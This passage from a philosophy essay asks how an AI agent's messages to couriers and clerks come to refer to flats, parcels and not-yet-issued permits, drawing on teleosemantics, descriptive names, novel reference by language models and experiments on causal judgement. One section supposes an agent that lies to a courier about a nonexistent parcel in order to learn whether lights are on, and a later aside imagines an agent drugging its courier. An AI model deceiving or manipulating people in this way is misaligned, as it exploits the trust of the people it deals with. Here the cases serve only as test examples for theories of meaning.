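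It could do so even if the landlord has renumbered the doors, which is a reason for caution. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green distinguishes what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. If his neighbour points out a wolfhound and calls it "that deerhound", she refers to the dog in front of her, but her words are about a different breed. Similarly, the woman may mean her home while the words "flat 12" refer to the flat that now has that number. Green argues that a language model's words keep their public meaning whatever anyone intends, because the model produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar.

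The deployers' intentions are also less able to settle what the agent refers to when it chooses its own means. If it finds a locksmith online and asks him to leave a key at "unit 4", neither the woman nor the firm has ever thought about unit 4. The firm may have a standing intention that the agent's addresses refer to whatever its sources used them for, just as the bank's arrangement covers customers whom no employee has met. But that intention can supply a referent only if the source refers to something. Anthropic presumably wanted its shopkeeping agent to use the names of real people, but "Sarah" referred to nobody.

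If deployers determine what the agent's words refer to, the message is about flat 12 before the courier opens it. This account therefore rivals the exchange view, on which the courier's response matters to what the message is about.

### Receivers who are deceived or do not care

Suppose the agent tells the courier that a parcel for flat 12 is waiting in the lobby. There is no parcel, and the agent only wants him to notice whether the lights are on upstairs. He gains nothing from the trip. If a message had content only when both sides benefited from it, this message would have no content, so it could not be a lie.

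Millikan's theory avoids this because it requires only that the benefit occur often enough. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss, imitates the alarm calls of other species and steals the food that frightened animals leave behind. The trick works because the calls are usually worth heeding, and the agent's lie works for the same reason. In *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob reports the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's argument that people need some vigilance to keep communication stable, since a hearer who trusts a liar is worse off than one who ignores him. If agents lied about parcels most of the time, couriers would stop responding, and the message would eventually lose the function that gives it content.

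Communication can survive a good deal of conflict. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search through hundreds of thousands of signalling games with three possible states. The more the two sides agreed about which actions were better, the more likely a game was to allow lasting informative signals. In a few games, though, such signals could last even when the sides ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. Lasting communication seems to be impossible only where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Even so, Stegmann (2009) concludes in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* that Millikan's theory does not account for the content of animal signals, because many of them lack the cooperation the theory requires.

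An indifferent courier is a harder case for this view than a deceived one. Suppose the courier gets a payoff of 1 for every trip, wherever the parcel ends up, and follows the agent's signals out of habit. Shea and colleagues count a state towards a signal's functional content only if both sides do better in that state than they would if the receiver made his best choice without signals. In the original game, each side gets 1 with signals and an average of 1/2 without them. The indifferent courier gets 1 either way, so by this definition signal A has no functional content, even though he takes every parcel to the right flat.

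That is hard to accept, since plenty of couriers are paid by the trip. A defender can reply that such a courier still gains from going to the right door, because his company will dismiss him if customers complain. Or she can follow Millikan and point to other people who have benefited from reading addresses correctly. The second reply works even for a courier whom nobody will ever check, but it means that the message would have had its content even if he gained nothing from it.

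### The agent's own plans

The exchange view can account for the content of even those notes and plans that the agent never sends to anyone, because Planer and Godfrey-Smith allow the sender and the receiver to be parts of one organism, or the same person at different times. Someone who writes herself a note on Monday and reads it on Wednesday is first the sender and then the receiver. This suits agents that keep written notes, because later steps of their work rely on notes made in earlier steps.

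Millikan suggests that human intentions are signs that both describe and direct, because the same inner state can guide our actions and our expectations. The agent's plan to have the parcel in flat 12 by evening could work the same way. It leads the agent to write to the courier, and it lets the agent tell the woman that she can expect the parcel today.

This is harder to say of the activity inside the agent's neural network. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that being next in a chain of causes does not make something a receiver. Neurons create new patterns of activity as well as passing signals along, and people are quick to see signs where there is no clear sender or receiver. Their warning is about brains, but it applies equally to the layers of a network.

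The notes also count against the claim that we cannot sensibly ask what the agent refers to on its own. When the new courier takes over in the game with two flats, the letter A comes to be about flat 14. But a note in the agent's memory that today's parcel is for flat 12 is still about flat 12, and the agent needs it to work out which letter to send. The agent is both the sender and the receiver of the note. The courier never reads it, though he affects whether the agent's use of it succeeds, as the depot's opening hours do.

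## Whether reference to one future outcome can be borrowed

The agent's note about today's parcel mentions a parcel and a flat that already exist, and other people referred to both before the agent did. The agent can borrow the word "delivery" from a community, but nobody has encountered tomorrow's delivery yet, so no chain of past use, of the kind Kripke described for names, leads back to it.

Often this does no harm, because the agent need not refer to the delivery. If it wants the parcel to be in flat 12 by tomorrow evening, it only has to refer to the parcel, the flat and the time. It can also refer to the boiler that the woman may have repaired, because the boiler is already in her flat. But some outcomes are things that don't exist yet. Suppose she needs a parking permit for Mill Street, and on Monday the agent asks the clerk to issue one. If the clerk agrees, there will be a permit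 on Tuesday that nobody could have pointed to on Monday.

### Descriptions and the names they introduce

On Monday the agent can use a description built from borrowed words, such as "the Mill Street permit that the town issues to her this week". The phrase picks out whatever permit fits it. If the clerk refuses to issue the permit, nothing fits the phrase, but it still makes sense, and the clerk had to understand it to refuse.

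The description doesn't specify which permit will be issued. If the clerk is ill and a colleague issues one instead, that permit fits just as well. This suits the agent's goal because any permit that fits will do, just as any taxi will usually do for someone who orders one.

A speaker can also use a description to introduce a name. The philosopher David Kaplan used "Newman 1" to name the first child born in the next century, and Gareth Evans used "Julius" to name whoever invented the zip. Chrisley explains in *Singular Terms and Reference* that Evans called these "descriptive names" and thought that they refer, but can help to express a thought even when they refer to nothing. If it turned out that nobody invented the zip, "Julius was rich" would still express a thought. Similarly, the agent could write in its notes "Call her new Mill Street permit P". If the clerk then refused the permit,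 the notes about P would still make sense, and the agent would have learned that there is no P.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a name lets anyone think about the individual itself, rather than whatever fits the description. Kaplan came to believe that it does, and Evans denied it. Inventing a name seems too easy a way to gain this ability. Coining "Newman 1" in 1990 would not have enabled anyone to think about a particular baby in the way that its parents later could.

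Many philosophers therefore require some real connection with the thing, which they call acquaintance. *Singular Reference Without Singular Thought* counts only perception and memory as acquaintance, so that people often refer to a particular thing without having a thought about it in this demanding sense. By that standard, an agent without senses cannot have such thoughts about flat 12 either, so the problem does not come from the permit being in the future.

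Robin Jeshion rejects the requirement. The astronomer Le Verrier introduced the name "Vulcan" for a planet he believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. There was no such planet, but Jeshion finds it plausible that Le Verrier had beliefs about Vulcan in particular. Her condition is roughly that the thing be significant for the thinker's plans and concerns. An agent that has organised its week around getting a permit might meet that condition, if it has plans in the relevant sense.

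Adams (1986), in *Time and Thisness*, gives a reason to think that the future does make a difference. He was born in 1937, and the history of the world up to 1935 could have continued without him. If there had been a proposition about him in particular in 1935, it would have existed even if he never had, with nobody for it to be about. Adams concludes that propositions about particular individuals do not exist before those individuals do. If he is right, the agent's request on Monday cannot be about one particular permit, and its content is the same whether or not the clerk grants it.

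One could try to avoid this conclusion by letting later events settle what earlier words referred to. Grindrod mentions a theory of this kind, Eliot Michaelson's "futurism", as a way of deciding between the meanings of an ambiguous word. Futurism would allow P to have referred to Tuesday's permit all along. But the clerk has to understand the request before she issues anything, so whatever futurism adds to the request's content cannot guide her.

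### When a language model invents a name

P has another problem if a language model coins it. If a model's words have meaning only because people used them before, a name that nobody has used should mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the "novel reference problem".

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending "bibliotechnism", the position threatened by the problem. It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people wrote without adding new ideas. Bibliotechnism also holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in a printed copy of the biography. It would still refer to him in a copy made by accident, such as when a page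 blows into a broken photocopier. The copy's meaning is "derivative" because it depends on the original's.

But language models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald first imagine a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together. A second program takes a real sentence and replaces the names in it with others. When it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

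Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models also preserve a property of word combinations, which they suggest is "intelligibility". A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Grammar alone is not enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this account, the agent's description of the permit can be meaningful even if nobody has ever written that phrase. The word "her" depends on the woman's messages and not on the training texts, but in an earlier draft Lederman and Mahowald counted the user's prompt among the sources of derivative meaning.

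Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal settings as a model trained on English, and would print the same strings. But a photocopier would also print the same marks in both communities, and they accept that photocopies mean what their originals mean. Their example shows that the machinery alone does not determine the meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald can agree with that, since they think the meaning comes from the texts.

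Invented names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state only facts. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference if nobody in the training texts called him that.

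In their stronger example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The training texts mentioned Robespierre, but the parts of the picture did not exist until the model drew them. The agent's P goes further, because it names something that does not exist yet and that somebody else will have to make.

### Who gives the new name its reference?

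Someone who denies that models have intentions could try to explain the new name by a person's intentions, perhaps those of the people who rated the model's answers during training. But Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without such training could also do the task well enough.

Reference might also be borrowed from the developers, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on their general intentions. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's invented names would refer.

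The user who wrote the prompt may have intended the name to stand for whoever the text describes. In reply, Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a random word generator happens to produce the same prompt, and they judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. This reply is less convincing because, by their own account, a randomly generated prompt means nothing as a whole, so it is unclear whether the model has been asked to name anybody.

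They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a theory that relies on readers can count too many things as referring. Suppose a frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could use the croak to predict the weather, but it would not be an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald find it simpler to suppose that the model itself intended the name to refer. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many circumstances and is easy to use. Supposing that an apple desires to fall explains nothing, because we have no independent way to tell when it has that desire. But if you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu teaches students and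 reads French. You can predict this much more easily by supposing that the model believes what you told it than by working through its calculations.

An interpretationist can therefore say that a model has intentions without saying that it is conscious, and the usual theory of how people introduce names then applies to models too. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It is evidence only if the names that models invent do refer. They have some sympathy for the opposite view that most of a model's text is meaningful but its invented names are not.

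Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that a new name needs an intention to determine whom it refers to. Suppose a human friend plays the same game and writes a similar text about Marion Starlight, but has mixed up the history and means Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre. If so, the friend's intention did not determine whom the name refers to, and a model does not need such an intention either.

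Not everyone will share their judgement. What Luke falsely believed about Peano was true of Gödel, but his words were still about Peano. One difference is that "Peano" already had a history when Luke picked it up, while "Marion Starlight" has only the text around it. Someone could still say that the friend has named Barras but got the facts of his life wrong.

In their positive account, Stone and Stojnić hold that a new name refers to something prominent in the situation that prompted its introduction. This works for the parts of a picture, but it does not extend easily to the permit, because on Monday there is no permit that could prompt anyone to name it.

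P has an advantage over "Marion Starlight", though, because the agent states in its note, in ordinary words, what P is to stand for. If those words have derivative meaning, P can get its reference from the description, as "Julius" does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the note only looks like a definition, but they would also say that everything else the agent writes only looks meaningful. So a name that the agent explicitly defines adds no new difficulty for those who accept that the agent's other words are meaningful.

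### How the clerk makes the permit and names it

On Tuesday the clerk issues the permit. *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), by the philosopher John Searle, explains how she can create a permit by making an entry. Some facts, such as the presence of snow on a mountain, hold whatever people think. Institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being money, depend on a community accepting a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Here, an entry by an authorised clerk counts as a permit under the town's parking rules.

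People have to accept the rule, but they need not have an opinion about every case it covers. Searle pointed out that a dollar bill would still be money if it fell into a crack in the floor at the printing works and nobody ever used it. Likewise, the permit exists once the clerk makes the entry, even if the woman has not heard about it.

Searle also described a class of speech acts called declarations, which make something the case by representing it as being the case. If the clerk enters "Permit 2231, one car, Mill Street", her words create the permit and name it at the same time. The courier, by contrast, does not usually name the delivery he makes. (A tracking number names the parcel.)

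When the clerk writes back that she has issued permit 2231, the agent can borrow the name "permit 2231" from her, much as Martha borrowed "Obama" from the conspiracy theorist. A chain of use now leads from the agent's notes to the clerk's message and from there to the permit. No such chain existed on Monday, however well the agent described what it wanted.

Grindrod uses Evans's distinction between "producers" and "consumers" of a name. Producers deal directly with the named thing and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers, such as everyone who now talks about Aristotle, rely on that shared information. Grindrod argues that language models can use names, but only as consumers. The clerk is a producer for "permit 2231" because she can open the entry and change it, while the agent is at first a consumer. But if the town lets the agent open the register and renew the permit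 itself, the agent will deal with the permit about as directly as she does, and it will be hard to deny that it is a producer too.

An agent that can use the permit's name may still be unable to think about the permit. Evans held that it is easy to acquire a name but hard to form an adequate idea of an object. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these claims conflict if using a name makes one able to think about its bearer, and that Evans's views need major changes. One could reply that an adequate idea of a permit is fairly easy to form. The number and the register distinguish it from every other permit in the town, whereas most people could not distinguish Aristotle from every other person.

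The borrowed name may also refer to something that doesn't fit Monday's description. Suppose the clerk misreads the request and issues permit 2231 for Mill Lane. The name refers to the permit she issued, but nothing yet fits the description "the Mill Street permit". If the agent keeps only the name, it may cross off the task. Keeping the description as well allows it to notice that it didn't get what it asked for.

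Sometimes a name is chosen before the thing it names exists, as when meteorologists choose names for Atlantic storms years before the storms form. Suppose the office reserves the number 2231 on Monday for whatever permit it may issue to the woman. The clerk has then introduced a descriptive name like "Newman 1", and the agent can borrow it from the clerk before the permit exists. The chain leads back to the clerk's stipulation, and the description determines which permit the number refers to. So an agent can borrow reference to a single future outcome, but only if somebody has already described that outcome and attached a name to the description.

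### Monday and Tuesday on the four views

According to success semantics, nothing is missing from the agent's request on Monday, because any valid permit for Mill Street would fulfil the agent's desire. If the agent learned from earlier applications, theories based on selection history can explain how its states come to be about permits in general, but permit 2231 played no part in that learning. The particular permit matters once actions depend on it. For example, if the woman changes her car and the agent enters "2231" in the town's online form, this works only if 2231 is her permit.

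A description does not need a causal chain to what it describes. It can therefore work even though on Monday there was no particular permit for the agent's message to reach, a fact someone might cite to argue that the clerk's decision breaks the chain. By Tuesday the relevant chain runs the other way, from the clerk's act to the agent's notes, and it does not matter that she could have refused. Similarly, parents' freedom to choose a baby's name does not prevent later speakers from referring to the child.

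The view that reference comes from a language community needs a different explanation for each day. On Tuesday the agent borrows a name, but on Monday it borrows only words, and their separate histories do not explain how they combine to describe something new. To fill that gap, the view needs something like Lederman and Mahowald's idea of intelligibility, even for a request this ordinary.

A single outcome is harder for the exchange view to explain, because the view ties a sign's functional content to a stable pattern of use, and the town will issue permit 2231 only once. A defender of the view can answer that the practice of numbering permits is stable, and that each new number gets its content from the same rule as the old ones. But P isn't part of any such practice. Suppose the agent uses P for the permit in its request, and the clerk takes it as a label for the application. They could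 exchange several messages without any trouble. On the exchange view, P would not be definitely about either the permit or the application until a message such as "P has expired" required the clerk to do one thing for an application and another for a permit.

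## Whether it matters that the person can refuse or correct the message

The clerk who issued permit 2231 could have refused the request. She could also have noticed that the agent had named the wrong street and issued the right permit anyway. Anyone who thinks that a person's decision breaks the link between message and outcome will worry about refusals, because the outcome then depends on the clerk's willingness as well as on the message. Corrections get the woman her permit, but if the clerk fixes every mistake, the agent succeeds whatever it writes. It is then hard to see how success could make its words refer to one street rather than another.

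An intermediary repairs a mistaken or vague message by correcting it, so that the intended outcome still comes about. Repair and refusal have different effects on theories that tie reference to success, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A courier in numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The agent writes to a courier about the woman's parcel, and he reads the message in time with probability 0.95. If he reads it, he agrees to do the job with probability 0.90. If he agrees and the address is right, he completes the delivery with probability 0.98. A message with the right address therefore succeeds with probability

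*c* = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.838

If the address is wrong, the parcel reaches her only if he corrects the mistake, perhaps by checking the names beside the doorbells. Let *r* be the probability that he corrects it, and assume that the delivery is then as likely to succeed as if the address had been right. A message with the wrong address then succeeds with probability *rc*. Getting the address right raises the chance of success by *c* − *rc* = *c*(1 − *r*).

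| Chance of repair, *r* | Success with right address | Success with wrong address | What accuracy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.838 | 0 | 0.838 |
| 0.3 | 0.838 | 0.251 | 0.587 |
| 0.9 | 0.838 | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0 |

Refusals lower *c*. If the courier agreed to only half the jobs, *c* would fall to about 0.47, and an accurate address would help less. But as long as he never repaired a wrong address, every parcel that arrived would still have had the right one on it. Refusals would make the address irrelevant only if he refused every job, and then the agent would have no successes to explain. If he instead repaired every wrong address, the agent would succeed most of the time, whatever address it wrote.

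A delivery is weaker evidence that the address was right if the courier sometimes repairs wrong addresses. Suppose that the address is as likely to be right as wrong before he sets out, that he accepts a job with probability *c*, and that he repairs a wrong address with probability *r*. If the parcel arrives, the probability that the address was right is *c*/(*c* + *rc*), which simplifies to 1/(1 + *r*). If he never repairs mistakes, a single delivery makes it certain that the address was right. If he repairs nine mistakes in ten, the probability rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Because *c* cancels out, a delivery by a courier who turns down most jobs is rarer but is as good a sign of a right address as one by a courier who never refuses.

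So a theory of reference based on success can still work if people often refuse, as long as it requires only that a true belief make success more likely, as Nanay does, and not that it guarantee success, as Whyte does. The arithmetic measures how much the address matters to success, but the courier's good health matters too, so something else has to explain why the agent's belief is about the address and not about his health.

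### What complete repair leaves untouched

Even when *r* is 1, the agent's message may still depend on the world, because a repair has to draw on some information. A courier who corrects a wrong number by reading the names beside the doorbells needs to know whose parcel it is. If he gets the recipient's name from the message, the delivery no longer depends on the agent having the right number, but it does depend on the agent having the right name. The message's wording would be irrelevant only if the courier would bring her the parcel whatever the message contained, in which case the message would serve only as a signal to start.

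The agent's belief can also get its content from other tasks. Suppose the agent uses its note of the address equally often for messages to this courier and for an online form that tells senders where to post her letters. Nobody checks the form, so letters sent using it reach her nine times in ten if the flat number is right and never if it is wrong. Averaged over both uses, an accurate note raises the chance of success by 0.45, although it makes no difference with the courier. The note therefore still has content if the rest of the agent's work depends on it.

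On theories based on selection history, past tasks also matter. If the agent learned to look up addresses while working with couriers who corrected nothing, accuracy helped produce the successes that shaped its habits. The habits keep that function, at least for a time, when a more helpful courier takes over. But if the agent had only ever worked with couriers who corrected everything, accurate flat numbers would have helped it no more than random ones, so nothing in its successes could make "12" refer to flat 12.

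The other views disagree about such an agent. If it borrows its words from the residents and the post office, its "flat 30" refers to flat 30, and the courier corrects its mistake every day. On the exchange view, the number isn't really a signal to this courier, because he does the same thing whichever number he sees. That fits how he uses the number, but then it's hard to call his work a repair. His work is a repair only if the message was wrong, and the message can be wrong only if "flat 30" already refers to a flat where the recipient doesn't live. So a defender of success semantics who wants to say that this courier repairs mistakes has to explain the message's content by something other than his deliveries.

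### "The usual place"

Vague messages are different, because the courier may have to supply something that the agent never had in mind. Suppose the agent writes "Please leave it in the usual place", a phrase it has seen in the woman's old e-mails, but doesn't know where the place is. The courier knows that she likes her parcels in the cupboard under the stairs, so he leaves this one there. He has made the request succeed, and one could suspect that he has also given it its meaning, so that the agent now defers to him.

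On the simplest reading, the agent doesn't need to defer to the courier. "The usual place" describes wherever people usually leave her parcels, and the agent can borrow those words from the language community. The description fits the cupboard because couriers have left parcels there in the past. If they had always used the porch, it would have fitted the porch. The courier's habits therefore help to determine which place the agent's words pick out, but he has no more authority over the word "usual" than anyone else. His role is like the clerk's when she issued the permit, since her act made a certain permit fit the agent's description.

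The agent also doesn't start deferring to him when he corrects it. Suppose it tells the woman that her parcel is in the porch, and he writes back that he always uses the cupboard. Willingness to accept correction is a sign of deference, but people also accept corrections about plain facts, such as when a depot closes. Here the agent has learned where the parcel is, and its standard for what counts as the usual place hasn't changed.

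The agent could, however, come to defer to the man who leaves the parcels. It might write in its notes that "the usual place" refers to whatever he calls by that name. If he then began to call the porch "the usual place" before he had ever left a parcel there, the agent's phrase would refer to the porch, even though the description still fitted the cupboard.

When the courier silently repairs a mistake, the agent has even less chance to defer to him. If it writes "flat 21" by mistake and he goes to flat 12 without mentioning it, the agent never learns that he departed from its words, so it cannot adjust its use to his. If "flat 21" meant wherever he took the parcel, he could never have found a mistake in it. On the exchange view, "the usual place" may be a better candidate for content that the two of them make together. The agent keeps using the phrase, he keeps going to the cupboard, and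 both benefit, but this works only because the woman looks in the cupboard.

### Stable and sensitive causes

The probability *c* describes how often the courier delivers as things are, but not how easily that could change. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, develops David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. A causal relation is sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail under changes that are not far-fetched. It is insensitive, or stable, to the extent that it would survive such changes.

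If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, the same throw would also have broken the bottle in a light wind, at another temperature or a minute later. Now suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but the scratch would not have led to it if Billy had been away or had made no promise. Lewis's example was a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Other applicants then take other jobs, people meet and have children they would not otherwise have had, and in time those children die. Their deaths depend on the letter, but so many things could have turned out differently that we hesitate to say the letter caused them.

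Woodward thinks that we give special weight to changes in what people choose. In one of his cases, a pilot named Billy shoots down an enemy plane that would have attacked another pilot, Suzy, who goes on to bomb her target. Many people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl suggested that people would hesitate less if preprogrammed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy pilot. Woodward thinks this is probably right, and his account explains why, since Suzy, unlike a drone, could have changed her mind.

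A relation that passes through a person's choice can still be fairly stable, although someone who thinks the courier breaks the chain could cite the drones in support. Woodward observes that the strange link between the scratch and the bottle becomes easier to understand once we split it into steps, because people like Billy keep their promises in a reasonable range of conditions. Similarly, a courier under contract delivers when it rains, when he is in a bad mood and when he dislikes the building. The clerk may be even more dependable, because her job requires her to deal with the notice and a colleague will do it if she is ill. The woman's decision about her boiler is less stable, because she would have left it alone if the plumber had quoted slightly more or the week had been milder.

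A high rate of success doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose a courier almost always delivers to a building, but only because his daughter lives there and he likes to visit her. If she moved, he would turn the jobs down. Another courier loses one parcel in six, but would lose the same share at any address in town. Woodward makes a related point about a poisoner choosing between a poison that works on almost anyone and one that works only in special circumstances. If the poisoner can't tell whether those circumstances hold, the first poison gives more control, even if the second is deadlier when they hold.

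It is less obvious that reference requires stability. A selection history contains only what actually happened, so deliveries by the devoted father can shape an agent's habits as well as anyone else's can. Shea's account also requires that a system be able to reach the outcome in varied circumstances, and an agent that relied on the father alone might fail this condition. But an agent can make the outcome stable, even if each of its couriers is unpredictable, by writing to somebody else when one refuses.

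### Experiments on intervening people

Woodward presents his view partly as a description of how people judge causes. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* credits the idea with a major influence on experimental research. Psychologists have directly tested whether people judge that a voluntary act interrupts a causal chain, although many of their experiments put the voluntary act at the start of the chain.

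Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tended to pick the most recent cause when a chain consisted of physical events, but traced the outcome back to an earlier cause if that cause was a human action. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, describe four earlier experiments on chains with bad endings, such as a forest fire. According to *Supplementary Material for “Effects of manipulation on attributions of causation, free will, and moral responsibility”*, people in those experiments preferred intentional actions to physical causes wherever the actions came in the chain. The supplement also reports a 2008 study by Lagnado and Channon, whose results fit a prediction it draws from Hart and Honoré that people should rate a later factor as more of a cause than an earlier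 one that only creates an opportunity for it.

None of these studies quite tests the courier case. According to the supplement, the later factor was always a physical event, and no study had one factor directly cause another to bring about the outcome.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, wrote stories that do. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one version of one of six stories, all of which ended in a death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a nut into a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up to avoid the splash and knocks over the table, which sends a man called Cedric backwards onto his head. In other versions, a pigeon drops the nut or a dog jumps up. The versions also differ in what the human characters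 foresee and intend. In some, the businessman jumps up in order to kill Cedric.

Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The tourist caused Cedric's death" from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 6 meant "agree". The table shows the average rating across all six stories for the person or thing that began the chain. Each row comes from a different experiment.

| What began the chain | Second cause did not intend the death | Second person intended the death |
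|---|---|---|
| Something non-human, such as the pigeon | 4.69 | 3.07 |
| A person who intended only the second person's action | 5.63 | 4.95 |
| A person who also intended the death | 6.21 | 6.08 |

In the first row, the second cause on the left was also non-human, such as the dog. In the other rows, that cause was a person who foresaw the death but did not intend it.

The pigeon's rating falls below neutral when the businessman kills on purpose, much as one would expect if a free act displaced an earlier cause. But the rating of a tourist who wanted Cedric dead hardly changes. In a later experiment that repeated this condition, it fell from 6.08 to 5.87, so people still agreed that the tourist had caused the death even though another person had deliberately caused it.

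Murray and Lombrozo ran their main statistical tests on the average of four ratings, for causation, moral responsibility, free will and blame. The later person's intention significantly lowered this average for the first cause in all three experiments in the table. In the experiment behind the last row, the average dropped by 0.61 points if the first person had not intended the death and by only 0.20 if he had. The smaller drop is more relevant to an AI agent that writes to a courier, because the agent's goal is for the parcel to arrive.

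They explain the pattern in terms close to Woodward's. If a wall blocks Romeo's way to Juliet, he looks for a way round it, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the obstacle. Intending an outcome therefore makes it depend more robustly on the person who intends it. When a mob boss hires a hitman, the outcome depends less robustly on the boss, since the hitman might disobey.

But the hitman's intention could also help the boss, because if he wants to finish the job, he too will find a way round a wall. In a similar case from Woodward, a musically gifted child seeks out music lessons in many different environments, so the link between her genes and her ability is stable even though it depends on her own choices. A courier who cares whether the parcel arrives may drop a job for reasons of his own, but he will also take the stairs when the lift is broken. Whether his intention makes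 the delivery more or less stable depends on how often he drops a job and how often he gets round an obstacle.

The stories differ from an agent's messages in that the tourist never asks the businessman to do anything, and the businessman never agrees to. Every outcome is also a death, which invites blame, and any non-human thing that starts the chain does so without intent. A study in which someone asks a courier to bring a parcel, and he willingly does, would be a fairer test.

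### How much these judgements matter for reference

People's causation ratings seem to depend on things that have little to do with reference. In their last experiment, Murray and Lombrozo had the tourist drop a pill that made the businessman want to kill. When the businessman then killed Cedric on purpose, the tourist's average causation rating was 6.52, compared with 5.87 when the tourist had only dropped a nut with the same aim. By that standard, an agent that drugged its courier would be more of a cause of the delivery than one that politely asked him. But its words would not be any more clearly about flat 12, and the same goes for an agent that lied to him.

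Blackburn's version of success semantics requires that parcels typically arrive partly because the woman lives in flat 12. The experiments did not test this kind of claim, although his use of the ordinary notion of something happening *because* of something else may make his version look more exposed to them. The participants judged who or what had caused a death, not which facts explained why somebody's plan had worked. A person could think that the courier caused the delivery and still accept that the woman's address explains why he found her.

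Woodward's own account gives another reason for caution. He divides the claim that one event caused another into two conditional claims, that the effect occurs if the cause does and that it doesn't occur if the cause doesn't. He argues that our judgements depend mainly on how stable the first claim is. It sounds odd to say that he wrote his essay because no large meteor hit him. A meteor strike would certainly have prevented the essay, but many people who aren't hit by meteors write nothing, and he might easily have written something else. Similarly, Hilton and colleagues found that participants' choice of a cause was more closely related to whether they thought it sufficient for the outcome than to how much the outcome varied with it.

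A courier who can refuse may not deliver the parcel even when the agent writes the right number, while one who can correct the message may deliver it even when the number is wrong. If the courier corrects every error, a wrong number no longer prevents delivery. If Woodward is right about how we judge causation, frequent refusal will make us more reluctant than correction does to say that the agent's message caused the delivery. But for a theory on which success determines content, a courier who quietly corrects every error is a bigger problem than one who often refuses.

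Such a theory can still use stability without adopting the weights that people give to different changes. Woodward accepts that human interests influence which changes we consider important, but he thinks that once we have specified a change, it is generally an objective matter whether the relation would survive it. For example, the courier and the building, not anyone's opinion about causes, determine whether the parcel would still have reached the woman if the agent had written "flat 30".

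## Whether outcomes reported by people shape what the agent represents

The agent never sees whether the parcel reached the woman. It gets a message from the courier that reads "delivered", or it hears nothing, or the woman complains the next morning. An outcome report is a person's statement to the agent that the outcome has or has not happened. According to theories based on selection history, such as Shea's, success can give the agent's states their content only if it has helped to shape the agent. If the agent learns of its successes only from reports, those reports shape it, and the courier contributes to reference both by delivering the parcel and by reporting the delivery.

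### Two conditions for being about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether anything inside a language model can be about the world if the model has only processed text. They argue that an internal state can be about something in the world if it has the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They do not claim that a model with such states has a mind or understands anything.

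The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a link to the world can count even if it passes through other people, since humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, instruments and one another. They admit that a language model depends on such indirect links completely, which makes it very different from an animal. The courier's report is a short link by comparison, since he was standing at the door an hour ago.

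The second condition is harder to establish. In a draft first posted in 2023 and later revised, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers only for accuracy, and a training method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Training then preserves internal states that carry information about the world because that information helps the model give true answers. A model can have states with this function even if it still occasionally makes things up.

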